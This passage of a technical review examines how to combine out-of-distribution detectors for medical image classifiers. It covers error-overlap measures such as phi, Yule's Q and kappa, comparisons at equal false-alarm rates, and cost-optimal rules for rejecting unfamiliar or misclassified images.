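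Assuming that two detectors miss images independently often underestimates how many OOD images both will miss. Some OOD images are hard for any detector, and these are more common among the images the first one missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* likewise explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. In the worked example, the second detector catches 70% of all OOD images, but if the misses overlap as much as possible, it catches only 10 of every 40 that the first one missed.

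Fanshawe and colleagues describe 1,309 people with symptoms who twice took the faecal immunochemical test, which looks for traces of blood that may indicate bowel cancer. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a positive result on either test should have raised sensitivity to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer. The second test also added 48 false alarms, bringing the false alarm rate to 13.6%. This was below the 18.9% expected under independence because the two tests' false alarms overlapped.

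Ten cancers are too few to show that a repeat test never helps, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. Repeating the same test is also an unfavorable example of combining detectors. A softmax score and a feature score should overlap less than a test does with itself, but how much less must be measured, for example with correlation coefficients.

When a system flags an image if either detector does, the best second detector misses different OOD images from the first but raises false alarms on the same ID images. The second detector helps less if it misses the same OOD images as the first, while false alarms that the two share add nothing to the combined total.

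### Comparing at the same number of false alarms

If the thresholds stay the same, flagging an image when either detector flags it catches at least as many OOD images as the first detector alone. Even a second detector that flags 5% of all images at random will raise the catch rate, because it will catch a few of the OOD images that the first one missed. A fair comparison therefore has to hold total false alarms fixed.

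For example, suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ID images and on 2 for OOD images. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 63.9% of OOD images. Now add a second detector that is just as good and independent of the first. To keep the total at 5%, each detector's false-alarm rate $\alpha'$ must satisfy

$$1 - (1-\alpha')^2 = 0.05,$$

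so $\alpha'$ is 2.53% and both thresholds rise to about 1.95. Each detector alone now catches only 51.8%, but together they catch $1 - 0.482^2$, or 76.8%.

If the second detector is uninformative, it flags 2.53% of OOD images, the same rate as for ID images. The pair then catches $1 - 0.482 \times 0.975$, or 53.0%, of OOD images, 10.9 points less than the first detector catches alone.

| Detectors | Total false alarms | OOD images caught |
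|---|---|---|
| First alone | 5% | 63.9% |
| Either, equally good second, tightened thresholds | 5% | 76.8% |
| Either, uninformative second, tightened thresholds | 5% | 53.0% |
| First alone, looser threshold | 9.75% | 75.9% |
| Either, equally good second, original thresholds | 9.75% | 87.0% |
| Either, uninformative second, original thresholds | 9.75% | 65.7% |

With the thresholds unchanged, adding the good second detector would raise the catch rate from 63.9% to 87.0%. About 12 of those 23 points come from flagging more images, and the first detector would have gained them alone with a looser threshold. The uninformative detector would also appear to help, raising the catch rate by nearly 2 points.

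In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of joining two detectors of AI-generated images. They paired each of ten specialised visual detectors with each of eight general-purpose AI models, and flagged an image if either one called it fake, without changing any threshold. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, the median pair caught 9.4 percentage points more of the fakes but also flagged 9.0 points more of the real photographs. The two kinds of detector did miss some different fakes, and one general-purpose model caught 45 of the 94 that all ten visual detectors missed. But balanced accuracy, which averages the catch rate and the share of real photographs accepted, improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs, because the extra false alarms cancelled out the extra catches in most of them.

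### When the pair beats the first detector alone

Let $c_1(\alpha)$ be the share of OOD images that the first detector catches at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. Tightening it from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$ loses $c_1(\alpha) - c_1(\alpha')$. The pair comes out ahead only if the second detector catches more than that among the images the tightened first detector misses:

$$P(\text{second fires and first does not} \mid \text{OOD}) > c_1(\alpha) - c_1(\alpha').$$

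In the example, tightening loses 12.1 points. An equally good second detector wins back 25.0 points, and an uninformative one wins back 1.2.

To break even, an independent second detector has to catch a quarter of what the first one misses, with a false-alarm rate of only 2.53%. If the scores are normally distributed, this requires an AUROC of about 82%, which is higher than most of the scores in the last section reached on rulers or ink.

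A weaker second detector can still help if the false alarms are split unevenly. If the first detector keeps a 4% false-alarm rate and the second gets about 1%, a second detector that only breaks even under an equal split raises the catch rate from 63.9% to 65.9%. If the second detector is uninformative, the best split allots it no false alarms.

A second detector can be worth adding even if it is uninformative about one kind of image. Suppose half of the OOD images shift only the first score and the other half shift only the second. At a 5% false alarm rate, the first detector alone catches 63.9% of one half and 5% of the other, an average of 34.4%. The pair catches 53.0% of each half at the same false alarm rate. If all the OOD images were of the first kind, the pair would do worse than the first detector alone, catching 53.0% instead of 63.9%. Whether a second detector helps therefore depends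 on the mix of OOD images, which a hospital rarely knows in advance.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found both outcomes with a single pair of methods. They describe the Bonferroni correction, a simple way to limit total false alarms by dividing the permitted rate equally among the scores. With two scores and a 5% limit, each gets 2.5%. This is slightly stricter than the 2.53% above, but it keeps the total within 5% however the false alarms overlap. In their experiments, they used a refinement based on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which flags an image if one score is very unusual or several are moderately unusual.

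At a 10% false-alarm rate, Mahalanobis scores from several layers of a network trained on ten classes of small photographs caught 95.2% of images from another photograph collection. Adding GRAM scores, which caught only 80.1% alone, lowered this to 92.8%. Adding an energy score instead raised it to 98.1%. With a different network and photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, adding GRAM scores to the Mahalanobis scores raised the catch rate from 87.9% to 96.2%. The GRAM scores alone caught 95.6% of the house-number images, so nearly all of the improvement came from including the better detector.

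Safe thresholds can also miss more OOD images than necessary. If the second detector were an exact copy of the first, tightening each to a 2.5% false-alarm rate would leave the total rate at 2.5% and catch 51.6% of OOD images. Keeping the original threshold would catch 63.9% and still meet the 5% limit. Counting the pair's actual false alarms on a separate set of ID images is a better way to set the thresholds.

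*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of an uninformative partner, using everyday images and models that match images to written class names. It converts each score to its percentile among ID images and flags an image if the lowest of its percentiles falls below a threshold. This is the "either" rule with equally strict detectors. The threshold always accepts 95% of ID images. Averaged over five tasks, a softmax-based score alone missed 42.6% of OOD images.

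| Score added to the softmax-based score | OOD images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| Random noise | 54.1% |
| Entropy | 47.2% |
| Strength of the best match | 32.0% |

The loss from noise, 11.5 points, is close to the 10.9 points in the invented example. Adding the strength of the best match helped because softmax discards that information, whereas entropy largely repeats what softmax already measures. An exact copy of the softmax score would have caused no loss, so entropy must have added some false alarms without catching enough OOD images to make up for them.

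De la Jara and colleagues developed their added scores on smaller versions of the same five tasks, so the 32.0% probably overstates how well the scores work. In a wider test with nine models, their full method, which adds two scores, reduced misses by 5.7 points on average, but it increased misses in 55 of 135 comparisons, by as much as 16 points.

A second detector can be worse than random. In *SABRE*, several confidence scores that did well on everyday images had AUROCs below 50% on tissue images. The "either" rule limits the damage, because the pair always catches at least what the tightened first detector catches, 51.8% in the example. *SABRE* avoids the problem by giving no weight to any detector that does no better than chance on a calibration set from the site where the detectors will be used. The calibration set must include labelled OOD examples, because AUROC can't be calculated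 without them.

### Choosing a rule by its cost

If the thresholds are fixed, perhaps by a manufacturer, the choice between "either" and "both" depends on which error is worse. In the example with miss rates of 40% and 30%, assuming independence, "either" catches 46 more of every 100 OOD images than "both" and flags 9.5 more of every 100 ID images. If 1 image in 100 is OOD, "either" produces about 20 extra false alarms for each extra OOD image it catches.

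"Either" suits a screening service in which a person reads only the flagged scans. If an unsuitable scan is missed, it gets an automatic answer and nobody looks at it, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reader's time. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly prefer "either" for the bowel cancer test because a missed cancer is so serious.

Requiring both detectors to agree before flagging an image makes more sense if a radiologist reads every scan anyway and a flag sends the patient for a repeat scan or a specialist referral. The radiologist may well notice an image that the detectors missed, but a false alarm leads to a needless appointment for the patient and perhaps more radiation.

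If the thresholds can be adjusted, the harm from misses and false alarms should determine the allowed false-alarm rate, and the two rules should be compared at that rate. To reach a total rate of 5%, "both" needs much looser thresholds than "either". If the two detectors are independent, each can raise false alarms on 22.4% of ID images. If both are as good as the first detector in the normal example, "both" catches 79.7% of OOD images, slightly more than the 76.8% for "either". If the second is uninformative, "both" catches only 20.0%, compared with 53.0% for "either", because the pair can't flag an image unless the second detector also flags it. Another option is to add the scores before applying a threshold, though this has its own weaknesses.

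Flagging an image when either detector flags it is usually safer for medical images, because an artefact often affects only one of the two scores. Requiring both detectors to flag it is worth considering when there is good evidence that both respond to the images the hospital most needs to catch.

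## How is the overlap between two detectors' errors measured?

In the last section's example, the two detectors miss 40% and 30% of OOD images, so the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Measuring that share requires setting both thresholds, running both detectors on the same OOD images and counting the images that both miss. Many papers instead report the correlation between the two scores, which needs no threshold but measures how closely the scores vary together rather than how often both detectors miss the same image.

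### Correlated scores and shared errors

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Both use the whole range of scores, whereas a miss depends only on whether a score falls above or below the threshold.

Suppose two detectors each score eight OOD images and flag any image that scores above 5. The scores below show two invented cases. In both, each detector misses two of the eight images.

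| Scores (first detector, second detector) | Pearson | Spearman | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) twice, (6, 4) twice, (20, 20) four times | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0 |
| (4, 4) twice, (6, 10) three times, (10, 6) three times | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2 |

In the first case, the four strangest images produce nearly all of the correlation, but the misses are among the other four, where the detectors disagree. In the second, the detectors miss exactly the same images, but they rank the other six in opposite orders, so the Pearson correlation doesn't reflect the shared misses. If the scores had a joint normal distribution, the correlation and the two thresholds would determine the number of joint misses, but there is little reason to expect that distribution when a test set mixes several kinds of OOD image.

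Two scores can also be uncorrelated because one of them is useless. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) starts with a Mahalanobis-type score on everyday images and adds a second score to it, in 24 combinations of network and benchmark. Adding random noise, which is uncorrelated with the first score, didn't improve FPR95 in any of them and made it 0.8 points worse on average. Adding a second Mahalanobis-type score improved it by 3.1 points on average, almost as much as the 3.4 points from a different kind of score, which measures how unusual an image's path through the network's layers is.

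### One table of catches and misses

Suppose detectors A and B, with their thresholds fixed, give these results on 200 OOD images.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A misses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The joint miss rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the misses were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. A system that flags an image when either detector does will miss 20% of OOD images, so the joint miss rate is the most important measure of overlap for that system. Researchers who study classifier ensembles call it the double-fault rate, and *Data-Driven Logistic Regression Ensembles With Applications in Genomics* (2021) credits it to Giacinto and Roli.

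The conditional miss rate is the easiest measure to interpret for a hospital that already uses A. B misses 40 of the 80 images that A missed, or 50%, compared with 30% of all OOD images. Adding B would therefore catch half of A's misses, less than the 70% expected from B's overall catch rate. Swapping the detectors changes the rate, since A misses 40 of the 60 images that B missed, or 67%.

Three other measures condense the table into one number between −1 and 1. Write $n_{11}$ for the images both catch, $n_{10}$ for those only A catches, $n_{01}$ for those only B catches and $n_{00}$ for those neither catches. Phi is the Pearson correlation after replacing every catch with 1 and every miss with 0:

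$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{120 \times 80 \times 140 \times 60}} = \frac{3200}{8980} = 0.36$$

The four numbers under the root are the table's row and column totals. Yule's Q has the same numerator and a simpler denominator, as in *ConvBoost* (2023):

$$Q = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{n_{11}n_{00} + n_{10}n_{01}} = \frac{3200}{4800} = 0.67$$

Cohen's kappa asks how much the detectors agree beyond chance. They agree on 140 of the 200 images, or 70%. With these catch rates, independent detectors would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, so

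$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = 0.35.$$

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) uses a formula for kappa with a slightly different denominator from Cohen's. This formula gives 0.36 here and matches Cohen's kappa only when both detectors have the same miss rate.

All three measures are zero when the misses are independent, but otherwise they aren't interchangeable. Phi is the most convenient, because a reader who also knows the two miss rates, $m_1$ and $m_2$, can recover the joint miss rate $J$:

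$$J = m_1 m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The joint miss rate here is 0.12 + 0.356 × 0.2245, or 20%. Calculating it requires each detector's miss rate as well as phi. If each detector missed only 10% of OOD images, the same phi would give a joint miss rate of 4.2%, over four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

A second detector can still help when Q or phi is high. If all 60 of B's misses were among A's 80, Q would be 1 and phi would be 0.80, the highest phi possible with these two miss rates, but B would still catch 20 images that A missed.

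A value near zero doesn't show that two detectors are worth combining either. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, compared detectors of AI-generated images and measured phi on the AI-generated images alone. A phi of zero means only that two detectors' catches are unrelated, although Ali interprets a phi near zero as meaning that the detectors are fully complementary. If each detector tended to catch the images the other missed, phi would be negative. Of 2,000 AI-generated images, one detector caught 1,701 and another caught 150, including 132 that the first also caught. These counts give a phi of 0.02, but the weaker detector added only 18 images to the stronger one's total. Similarly, in the ensemble experiments in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, a high kappa helped to rule out bad combinations, but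 a low one didn't guarantee the best accuracy.

Some overlap is normal, so a measured overlap needs a baseline. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had language models look for errors planted in code and documents. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and 37% to 46% when different models did them. An OOD study could make the same comparison by training the classifier twice from different random seeds and measuring how much the two softmax scores' errors overlap. If a feature score's errors overlap with softmax's about as much as the two softmax scores' errors overlap with each other, the feature score is hardly a different detector in practice.

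### Separate tables for ID and OOD images

The table above governs misses. False alarms need a second table, made only from ID images.

Putting ID and OOD images in one table makes two detectors appear to overlap even when their flags are independent within each group. Suppose two such detectors each catch 70% of OOD images and flag 5% of ID images. In a test set that is half ID and half OOD, phi between their flags is 0.45 because both flag OOD images more often than ID images.

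Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same separation from theory. They derive the miss rate of a detector that adds up scores for the parts of an object, with a threshold that accepts a fixed share of ID images. The formula has separate terms for the covariance between scores on ID images and the covariance on OOD images. Positive covariance on ID images increases misses because it spreads out the ID totals, so the threshold must be looser to accept the same share of ID images.

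The ID table also needs far more images. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of ID images will both flag the same image only 1 time in 400. The three medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues have between 181 and 427 ID test images, so chance alone would produce about one joint false alarm at most. That is too few images to distinguish independent false alarms from mildly overlapping ones. They can still be used to count the images that either detector flags, which is the number of false alarms a hospital would have to handle.

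### How precise the count is

In the example, B misses 40 of the 80 images that A misses. That is a rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 61%. The interval excludes the 30% expected under independence, so the detectors share more misses than independence predicts, but B might catch anywhere from about 39% to 61% of A's misses. With 40 OOD images in the same proportions, B would miss 8 of the 16 images that A misses, and the interval would run from roughly 25% to 75%. Because that interval includes 30%, the study couldn't rule out independence.

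A better first detector leaves fewer misses to study, so more images are needed to measure the overlap. If A missed 5% of OOD images, it would take 1,600 OOD images to find 80 misses. The true rate of an event can also be above zero even when the count is zero. Ali gives 1.83% as the upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurs in 200 images.

These intervals are calculated as if every image were independent. Frames from one operation or slices from one scan resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

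### Images that are hard for every detector

Two detectors can work in entirely different ways and still miss the same images, because some images are hard for both. Suppose each detector misses 5% of far-OOD images and 75% of near-OOD images. The test set has equal numbers of the two, and within each group the detectors' misses are independent. Each detector then misses 40% overall, and multiplying the two overall rates gives 16%. The actual joint miss rate is

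$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 0.75) = 28\%.$$

About 94% of the images that A misses are near-OOD, and B misses three quarters of those. An image that A misses is therefore probably difficult for B too, even though A has no influence on B. Phi is 0.51 for the mixture but zero within each group.

More generally, if misses are independent within each group,

$$J = m_1 m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(d_1, d_2),$$

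where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two detectors' miss rates in each group, and the covariance weights the groups by their share of the images. When both detectors struggle with the same groups, the covariance is positive. When they struggle with different groups, it is negative, and the pair does better than independence would predict. If B instead missed 75% of far-OOD images and 5% of near-OOD ones, both detectors would still miss 40% overall, but they would jointly miss less than 4%.

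Some evidence from small everyday photographs suggests that different detectors find the same kinds of image difficult. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the scores that several detectors give to different kinds of OOD image. Flipped photographs and photographs with slight adversarial changes scored closest to the ID images, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored much further away. The order was very similar for every detector. The study compares whole groups of images, so it doesn't show whether the detectors missed the same individual images.

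Detectors built differently can still make similar errors. In *Relationship between Diversity and Perfomance of Multiple Classifiers for Decision Support* (2008), an ensemble of 21 structurally different classifiers had Q values of 0.88 to 0.91.

Anthony and colleagues' ResNet18 results on skin artefacts show the opposite pattern, because softmax did better on ink and the Mahalanobis score did far better on colour charts. If half the images contained each artefact and the two scores' misses were independent within each half, about 17% of images would be missed by both scores, compared with 21% from multiplying their overall miss rates. The 17% is calculated from published rates, not counted from images, so the real figure could differ.

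Overlap therefore depends on both the detectors and the images they are tested on. The same two detectors can look redundant on one mixture of images and complementary on another, so a study should give a separate table for each kind of OOD image as well as one for the whole set.

### Does splitting the features make failures independent?

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, try to build a pair of scores whose failures are nearly independent. They take the feature vector $z$ just before the classifier's last layer and split it into two perpendicular parts. One part lies along $w$, the weight vector of the predicted class, and the other is whatever remains:

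$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}$$

CORE standardises two scores and adds them. The first is the energy score, which measures confidence. The second measures whether the remainder points in the same direction as the average remainder for training images of that class.

The scores come from perpendicular parts of the features, but that doesn't make them fail almost independently, as Yang and colleagues argue it does. The parts are perpendicular within each image, whereas independence depends on how the scores vary from image to image. If three images had parts of length 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 3 and 3, the lengths would be perfectly correlated even though the parts were perpendicular in every image. The remainder also affects the energy, because energy uses the weights of every class and the remainder is perpendicular only to those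 of the predicted class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this crosstalk and argue that it should be limited in well-trained networks.

The overlap between two detectors' errors has to be measured. Correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 were reported in two tests and described as approximately independent. If misses were correlated to that degree, two detectors with miss rates of 40% and 30% would both miss 19% to 21% of OOD images, compared with 12% if their misses were independent.

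Their appendix gives separate correlations for ID and OOD images, and most are lower. For ResNet-18 they are 0.08 (ID) and 0.07 (OOD), whereas the main text gives 0.30 for that network on one OOD dataset. The main text plots ID and OOD images together, so pooling them may have raised the correlation. The table lists the separate correlations with the AUROC (%) of the better single score and of the two scores' sum.

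| Network | Correlation, ID | Correlation, OOD | Better single score | Sum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 |

The sum beat the better single score every time, which is good evidence that the second score adds information. But the largest gain came from WideResNet, whose scores were the most correlated, and the smallest came from a network whose scores were almost uncorrelated. This is the opposite of what someone choosing among these networks by correlation would have expected, though five networks are too few to establish a trend and WideResNet had the most room for improvement.

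On ResNet-18, the scores combined by two rival methods, NNGuide and ComboOOD, had correlations of 0.75 and −0.06 respectively. Yang and colleagues dismiss the second figure as an artefact because one of ComboOOD's two scores did no better than chance in that test. Yet ComboOOD had the best AUROC on that network, 87.7% compared with 82.1% for CORE, although CORE did better on average over the five networks. They infer from the correlations that the scores fail independently, but they don't tabulate how often both scores miss the same image, so the claim remains untested. All of the images are everyday rather than medical.

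### Counting unique detections

A unique detection is an OOD image that one detector catches and all the others miss. In the table of 200 images, detector A has 20 and detector B has 40. The count is easy to understand, but it favours detectors that flag many images. In Ali's smaller test of 200 AI-generated images and 200 real ones, the detector with the most unique detections, 10, also wrongly flagged 19% of the real images. A fair count compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

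In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) do this for three scores from one classifier. The first is energy. The second is a boundary score, which estimates the smallest change to the features that would change the classifier's decision. The third is a consistency score, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. Each score flags 5% of ordinary photographs, and so does the combination.

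The OOD images are adversarial photographs, with tiny pixel changes designed to make the classifier wrong. The table shows the percentage of these images that each score caught, with detections unique to that score in brackets.

| Network | Energy | Boundary | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.4 (3.6) | 8.8 (3.3) | 13.3 (8.9) | 13.2 |
| RegNet | 16.9 (9.2) | 12.9 (3.6) | 8.0 (1.6) | 10.5 |
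| ViT-B/16 | 6.8 (2.9) | 8.3 (3.2) | 6.3 (2.7) | 6.4 |
| Swin-T | 7.8 (2.5) | 10.2 (3.8) | 6.0 (2.4) | 6.8 |

The combination did worse than the best single score on all four networks. Gursoy and Mansard call the two comparable, which is fair for ResNet-50, but on RegNet the combination caught 10.5% and energy alone caught 16.9%. The combination beat the worst single score on every network, and because the best score changed from network to network, it offers some protection against choosing a poor one. Its advantage is clearer in AUROC.

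They also take the unique detections as evidence that the scores complement each other, but some would occur by chance. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would catch about 4% that the other two missed, because the other two miss so many. Only two of the twelve counts exceed this: consistency on ResNet-50 and energy on RegNet. Random flags would add more false alarms, because they would rarely fall on ID images that the other detectors had already flagged. The table doesn't give unique false alarms, so we can't tell whether the detections in the other ten counts justify the false alarms that came with them.

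Correlation would also have been a poor predictor of unique detections here. On ResNet-50, the consistency score had a rank correlation with the boundary score of 0.89 on ordinary images and 0.68 under one of the attacks, yet it had nearly the most unique detections of any score. On ViT-B/16, the energy score had correlations of only about 0.3 with the other two scores, but few unique detections.

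Gursoy and Mansard used another method to check whether the boundary score repeats the information in softmax. On ordinary images, its correlation with the largest softmax probability was between −0.68 and −0.88, depending on the network. They fitted a line that predicts the boundary score from softmax, subtracted the prediction and tested what was left. The remainder had an AUROC of 52% to 59% for finding wrong answers on ordinary images, and 55% to 70% for finding adversarial images. The boundary score was therefore largely redundant for finding ordinary mistakes but added some information for finding adversarial images. This test is useful before choosing thresholds, although it removes only the linear part of the relationship between the two scores.

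Results on adversarial images may not carry over to images that contain rulers or smoke, or that come from a new scanner, because an attacker chooses each change to mislead the classifier and can also choose it to evade the detector. When Gursoy and Mansard's attack targeted the combined score as well as the classifier, between 86% and 99% of images were both misclassified and unflagged.

### Medical studies

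Published tables of joint errors for medical OOD detectors are very hard to find. Studies usually report each detector's accuracy separately, even when they run several on the same images. For example, *CheXmask-U* (2025) tests two kinds of score from networks that outline anatomy on chest X-rays. For one network, a score based on the outline's uncertainty had an AUROC of 98%, and a score based on the network's internal features had one of 93%. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the feature score catches any X-ray that the uncertainty score misses.

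The two-filter experiment of Anthony and Kamnitsas came closer to measuring the overlap, because it showed that softmax and the Mahalanobis score remove different images, but the paper's text doesn't include the number of images both accepted. The faecal test results in the last section include the joint counts, but they cover only ten cancers and don't involve images.

The missing tables of joint errors would take little extra work to produce. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 methods on the same images, which makes 276 pairs. The saved scores from such a benchmark are enough to count the joint errors of every pair at any threshold.

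## What is the best rule when a system must reject both unfamiliar images and its own mistakes?

A classifier can give a wrong diagnosis for an unfamiliar image or an ordinary one, and either error can harm the patient. A system that passes doubtful images to a person should try to catch both. It should accept ID images that the classifier gets right, and reject both ID images that it gets wrong and all OOD images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD.

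Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection counts the rejection of any in-distribution image as a false alarm, even if the model's diagnosis was wrong. In selective classification with OOD data (SCOD), rejecting a misdiagnosed image prevents an error. A score can therefore improve at one task while getting worse at the other.

### Why a better OOD detector can do worse

Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 classifier on everyday photographs from 200 classes. It misclassified 19% of its ID test images. They also tested it on nine sets of OOD images, ranging from closely related classes to random noise. The table shows what two scores let through when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images that the classifier gets right. They sort eight of the nine sets into "close" and "far", and the averages for those groups are calculated from the results for each set.

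| Score | ID errors accepted | OOD accepted, all nine sets | OOD accepted, four close sets | OOD accepted, four far sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.1% | 43.3% | 44.8% | 37.6% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 17.7% |

Energy is the better OOD detector on average, but it accepts many more of the classifier's own mistakes, and this weakness explains part of its advantage in OOD tests. An ordinary OOD test sets the threshold to accept 95% of all ID images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Softmax gives many of these errors low scores, so its threshold has to drop to accept them, and it then accepts more OOD images too. Energy ranks the errors closer to correctly classified images, so its threshold can stay stricter.

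Suppose 1,000 ID images arrive and the classifier gets 190 of them wrong. Softmax accepts 99 of the errors and energy accepts 133. To offset those 34 extra errors, energy must stop 34 more OOD images than softmax does, which takes about 420 OOD images at its average advantage of eight percentage points. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, energy is the better choice only when OOD images make up more than about 30% of all arrivals. On the close sets, energy has no advantage to offset the extra errors.

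Xia and Bouganis found the same kind of crossover when they varied the share of OOD images and the relative penalty for the two errors. Softmax was best when ID errors accounted for most of the harm, but other scores did better as OOD images became more common or accepting them was penalized more heavily.

### Finding mistakes on medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) gave early evidence that softmax is hard to beat at finding mistakes in medical imaging. They compared nine confidence scores, including softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and two scores that use distances between features. They tested these on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None of the others consistently beat softmax, and the result held with two other network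 designs.

Ensembles were usually more accurate than single networks, but they weren't consistently better at detecting their own errors. TrustScore, one of the distance scores, compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. It did well on some datasets but poorly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes' features overlapped more. Softmax was still far from adequate, because on most datasets a threshold that rejected 20% of the right answers let through a large share of the wrong ones.

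Bernhardt and colleagues tested only ID errors, so their results don't show how the scores would perform if the system also had to reject unfamiliar images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, came closer to the full task. They tested nine scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, cell microscopy and CT scans of lung nodules. Some test images came from new clinics or showed subtypes of disease that were absent from training, and others were altered with blur, noise or changes in brightness. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds.

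Softmax averaged over dropout passes did best overall. It matched or beat plain softmax in 12 of the 13 comparisons, usually by a small margin. But no score was reliable under every change. On skin lesions, the average error rate for plain softmax was 0.5% on familiar images, 0.8% on images from new clinics and 49.3% on new lesion subtypes. Even the best score had an error rate of 45.5% on the new subtypes. Another score did better than all the others on skin images from a New York hospital but fell behind on those from a Barcelona hospital.

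Bungert and colleagues did not try combining two scores. All their images also have a right answer, even those showing a new lesion subtype, so rejecting an image from a new clinic, or one with a ruler in it, may discard a correct diagnosis. Xia and Bouganis, by contrast, count only images from new classes as OOD.

### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule for a system that knows exactly how common each image is among ID and OOD images. It depends on four costs:

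- $\ell(y, y')$ is the cost of answering $y'$ for an ID image whose true diagnosis is $y$. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0.
- $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of rejecting an ID image, for example the time a specialist takes to read it.
- $\varepsilon_2$ is the cost of answering on an OOD image. If some of those answers will be right, as with rulers, this should be an average over right and wrong answers.
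- $\varepsilon_3$ is the cost of rejecting an OOD image. It must be lower than $\varepsilon_2$, or there would be no reason to reject one.

Two properties of the image matter. The first is its expected loss, $r(x)$, which is the average cost of the classifier's answer if the image is ID. When every wrong answer costs 1, this is just the probability that the answer is wrong, and the usual estimate is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. The second is the density ratio,

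$$g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)},$$

where $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the distributions of OOD and ID images. A ratio of 4 means that this image is four times as likely to turn up among OOD images as among ID images. It doesn't mean that the image is probably OOD, because OOD images may be rare.

Let $\pi$ be the share of all images that are OOD. Answering on image $x$ contributes

$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\, p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2$$

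to the system's average cost, and rejecting it contributes

$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\, p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

The system should reject when the first amount is larger. Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and collecting the terms gives the rule that Franc and colleagues prove to be optimal. Reject the image if

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > \varepsilon_1.$$

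Suppose 5% of images are OOD. The loss is 1 for answering on an OOD image, 0 for rejecting one, and 0.2 for rejecting an ID image. The weight on the density ratio is then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For an image with an expected loss of 0.05 and a density ratio of 2, the total is 0.05 + 0.105 = 0.155, which is below 0.2, so the system accepts the image. If the density ratio is 4 instead, the total is 0.05 + 0.21 = 0.26, and the system rejects it.

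The second image still has only a 17% chance of being OOD, but rejecting it makes sense because a wrong answer is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only 1% of images were OOD, the total would be 0.09 and the system should accept the same image. The best rule therefore depends on the share of images that are OOD, which most hospitals don't know.

Hospitals may also find it hard to rate the harm of different errors on the same scale. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives in which the user sets limits instead, and the system makes as few errors as possible on the ID images it accepts. The first sets a minimum share of ID images accepted and a maximum share of OOD images missed. The second replaces the limit on misses with a minimum share of ID images among all accepted images. In both, the best score has the same form, $r(x) + \mu\, g(x)$, and only the weight $\mu$ and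 the threshold change. In the first, the best rule doesn't depend on how common OOD images are.

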